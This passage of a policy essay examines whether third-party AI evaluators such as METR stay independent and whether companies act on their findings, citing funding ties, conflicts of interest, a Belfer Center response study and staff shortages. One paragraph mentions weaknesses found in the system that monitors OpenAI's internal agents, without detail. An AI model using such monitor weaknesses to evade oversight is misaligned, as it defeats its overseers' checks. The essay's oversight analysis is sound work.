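**Free use of AI models.** METR accepts free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. Gyges points out that tokens are worth money, possibly millions of dollars. In the Anthropic assessment, METR used them mostly to analyse data. It couldn't spend them on salaries, so they were more like a computer an auditor borrows at a client's office than a fee. But if evaluators came to rely on free tokens for unrelated research, losing them would hurt that research. A donor could remove this problem by paying for the tokens.

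METR is well funded for its field, so it is unlikely to need a developer's fee soon. METR's *Updates* lists around $71 million in donor commitments raised in the six months to August 2026, or about $2 million for each of its roughly 35 employees.

Gyges objects that some of METR's money traces back to people who own part of Anthropic. The foundation Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, financed a programme at the RAND Corporation that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof. Even if the $71 million includes this grant, the grant is only about a seventh of the total. That gives the funders little power to influence a particular report, though it would be better for METR to have no such link to a company it evaluates.

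METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges can quote this disclosure as evidence. An accountant with close personal ties to a client would normally have to step aside. A rule that strict might exclude many of the people who understand AI safety, because so many of them have studied, worked or lived together.

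The field's small size also makes evaluators attractive recruits. The METR team member who had been in job talks with Anthropic received an offer and turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. The review helped, but removing the person from the team would have been better. The cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues propose would also help if evaluators were paid enough to accept them.

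Evaluators need a reputation for speaking up to satisfy donors and the public, and for keeping secrets to satisfy companies. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information. An evaluator that suffered a worse breach could lose access at every company, even if its audits were excellent.

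METR's published record suggests that it has not become lenient. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion that automated research posed a very low risk. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and badly framed questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also faulted the argument for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

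METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. It also agreed with Anthropic about the July models. Those judgements may well be right, and an evaluator shouldn't have to disagree with a company to prove its independence. But METR's criticism of a survey does Anthropic little harm. A harder test would come if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use and Anthropic stood to lose a lot of money by agreeing.

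### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

Even an evaluator willing to criticize a company changes little if the company ignores the findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, is the best evidence on how often this happens. Stephen Casper and colleagues collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluators had published between March 2023 and August 2026. Using the developers' own safety frameworks, they classed 211 of the findings as possible safety hazards in an identifiable model or company.

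Of the 211 findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of those 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response had to be a concrete step, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company had to credit the finding for it. The researchers documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one involved binding action.

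The true rate of response is probably higher than 14%, because a company that fixed a fault quietly or without naming the evaluator would count as not responding. Some companies may also have had good reasons to think a finding was wrong. The study does establish that outsiders usually can't tell whether a company has acted, so they also can't tell which companies habitually fail to act.

This affects deterrence. The detection threshold of 0.42 in the race example assumes that every company caught has to slow down. If only a share *a* of detections has consequences, the company faces an effective rate of

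d × a.

An auditor with a detection rate of 0.6 would need 70% of its findings to have consequences to reach an effective rate of 0.42. With the 14% from the Belfer study, the effective rate would be about 0.08. The comparison is rough because fixing a fault isn't the same as losing speed in a race, and quiet fixes would raise the figure. Still, it suggests that a government with a limited budget might gain more by making companies respond to findings than by paying for slightly better tests.

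Casper and colleagues recommend formal rules for response, repair and follow-up, like those in food, medicine and transport. A simple version would give the company a month or two to fix each serious problem, explain why it disagrees, or describe what it will do instead. The evaluator would then check the repair, a step that is easy to leave out. For example, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. OpenAI reported patching those that affected systems in use, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

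### Too few evaluators

Few people are available to do this work. Giving each of the six companies in the White House accord a team the size of METR's at Anthropic would take 36 embedded evaluators, one more than METR's entire staff. METR is also working with OpenAI, and Gyges doubts that more than a small fraction of METR's employees evaluate models directly. Apollo's six-person team at OpenAI equals at least 30% of the 15 to 20 employees that Brundage and colleagues counted at Apollo, though Apollo may have grown since.

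A small team can do valuable work if it chooses the question itself and the company can't withdraw it. Half a person-year of work was enough to show that the public and private versions of a risk report gave different impressions. Gyges concludes that such a small group could not even record what Anthropic is doing, let alone restrain it. That is true of a group asked to watch everything, and it is a good reason not to describe METR as a bank regulator. METR has in the past avoided calling its work auditing.

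Until recently, companies' reluctance to share information probably limited third-party evaluations more than the number of evaluators did. Now that two companies have given evaluators a little more access, a shortage of evaluators may become the main constraint. More money won't solve this quickly, since METR has already raised a lot and developers can offer the same people higher salaries and equity. Having one evaluator work at several rival companies requires fewer staff, but then one organisation's blind spots affect the whole industry.

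When METR's access was announced, Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would let a new evaluator or a government tester rerun a specialist's work without first spending years learning to design tests. They would also let larger, less specialised firms handle routine checks, so that specialists could spend their time looking for dangers that nobody has yet written a test for.
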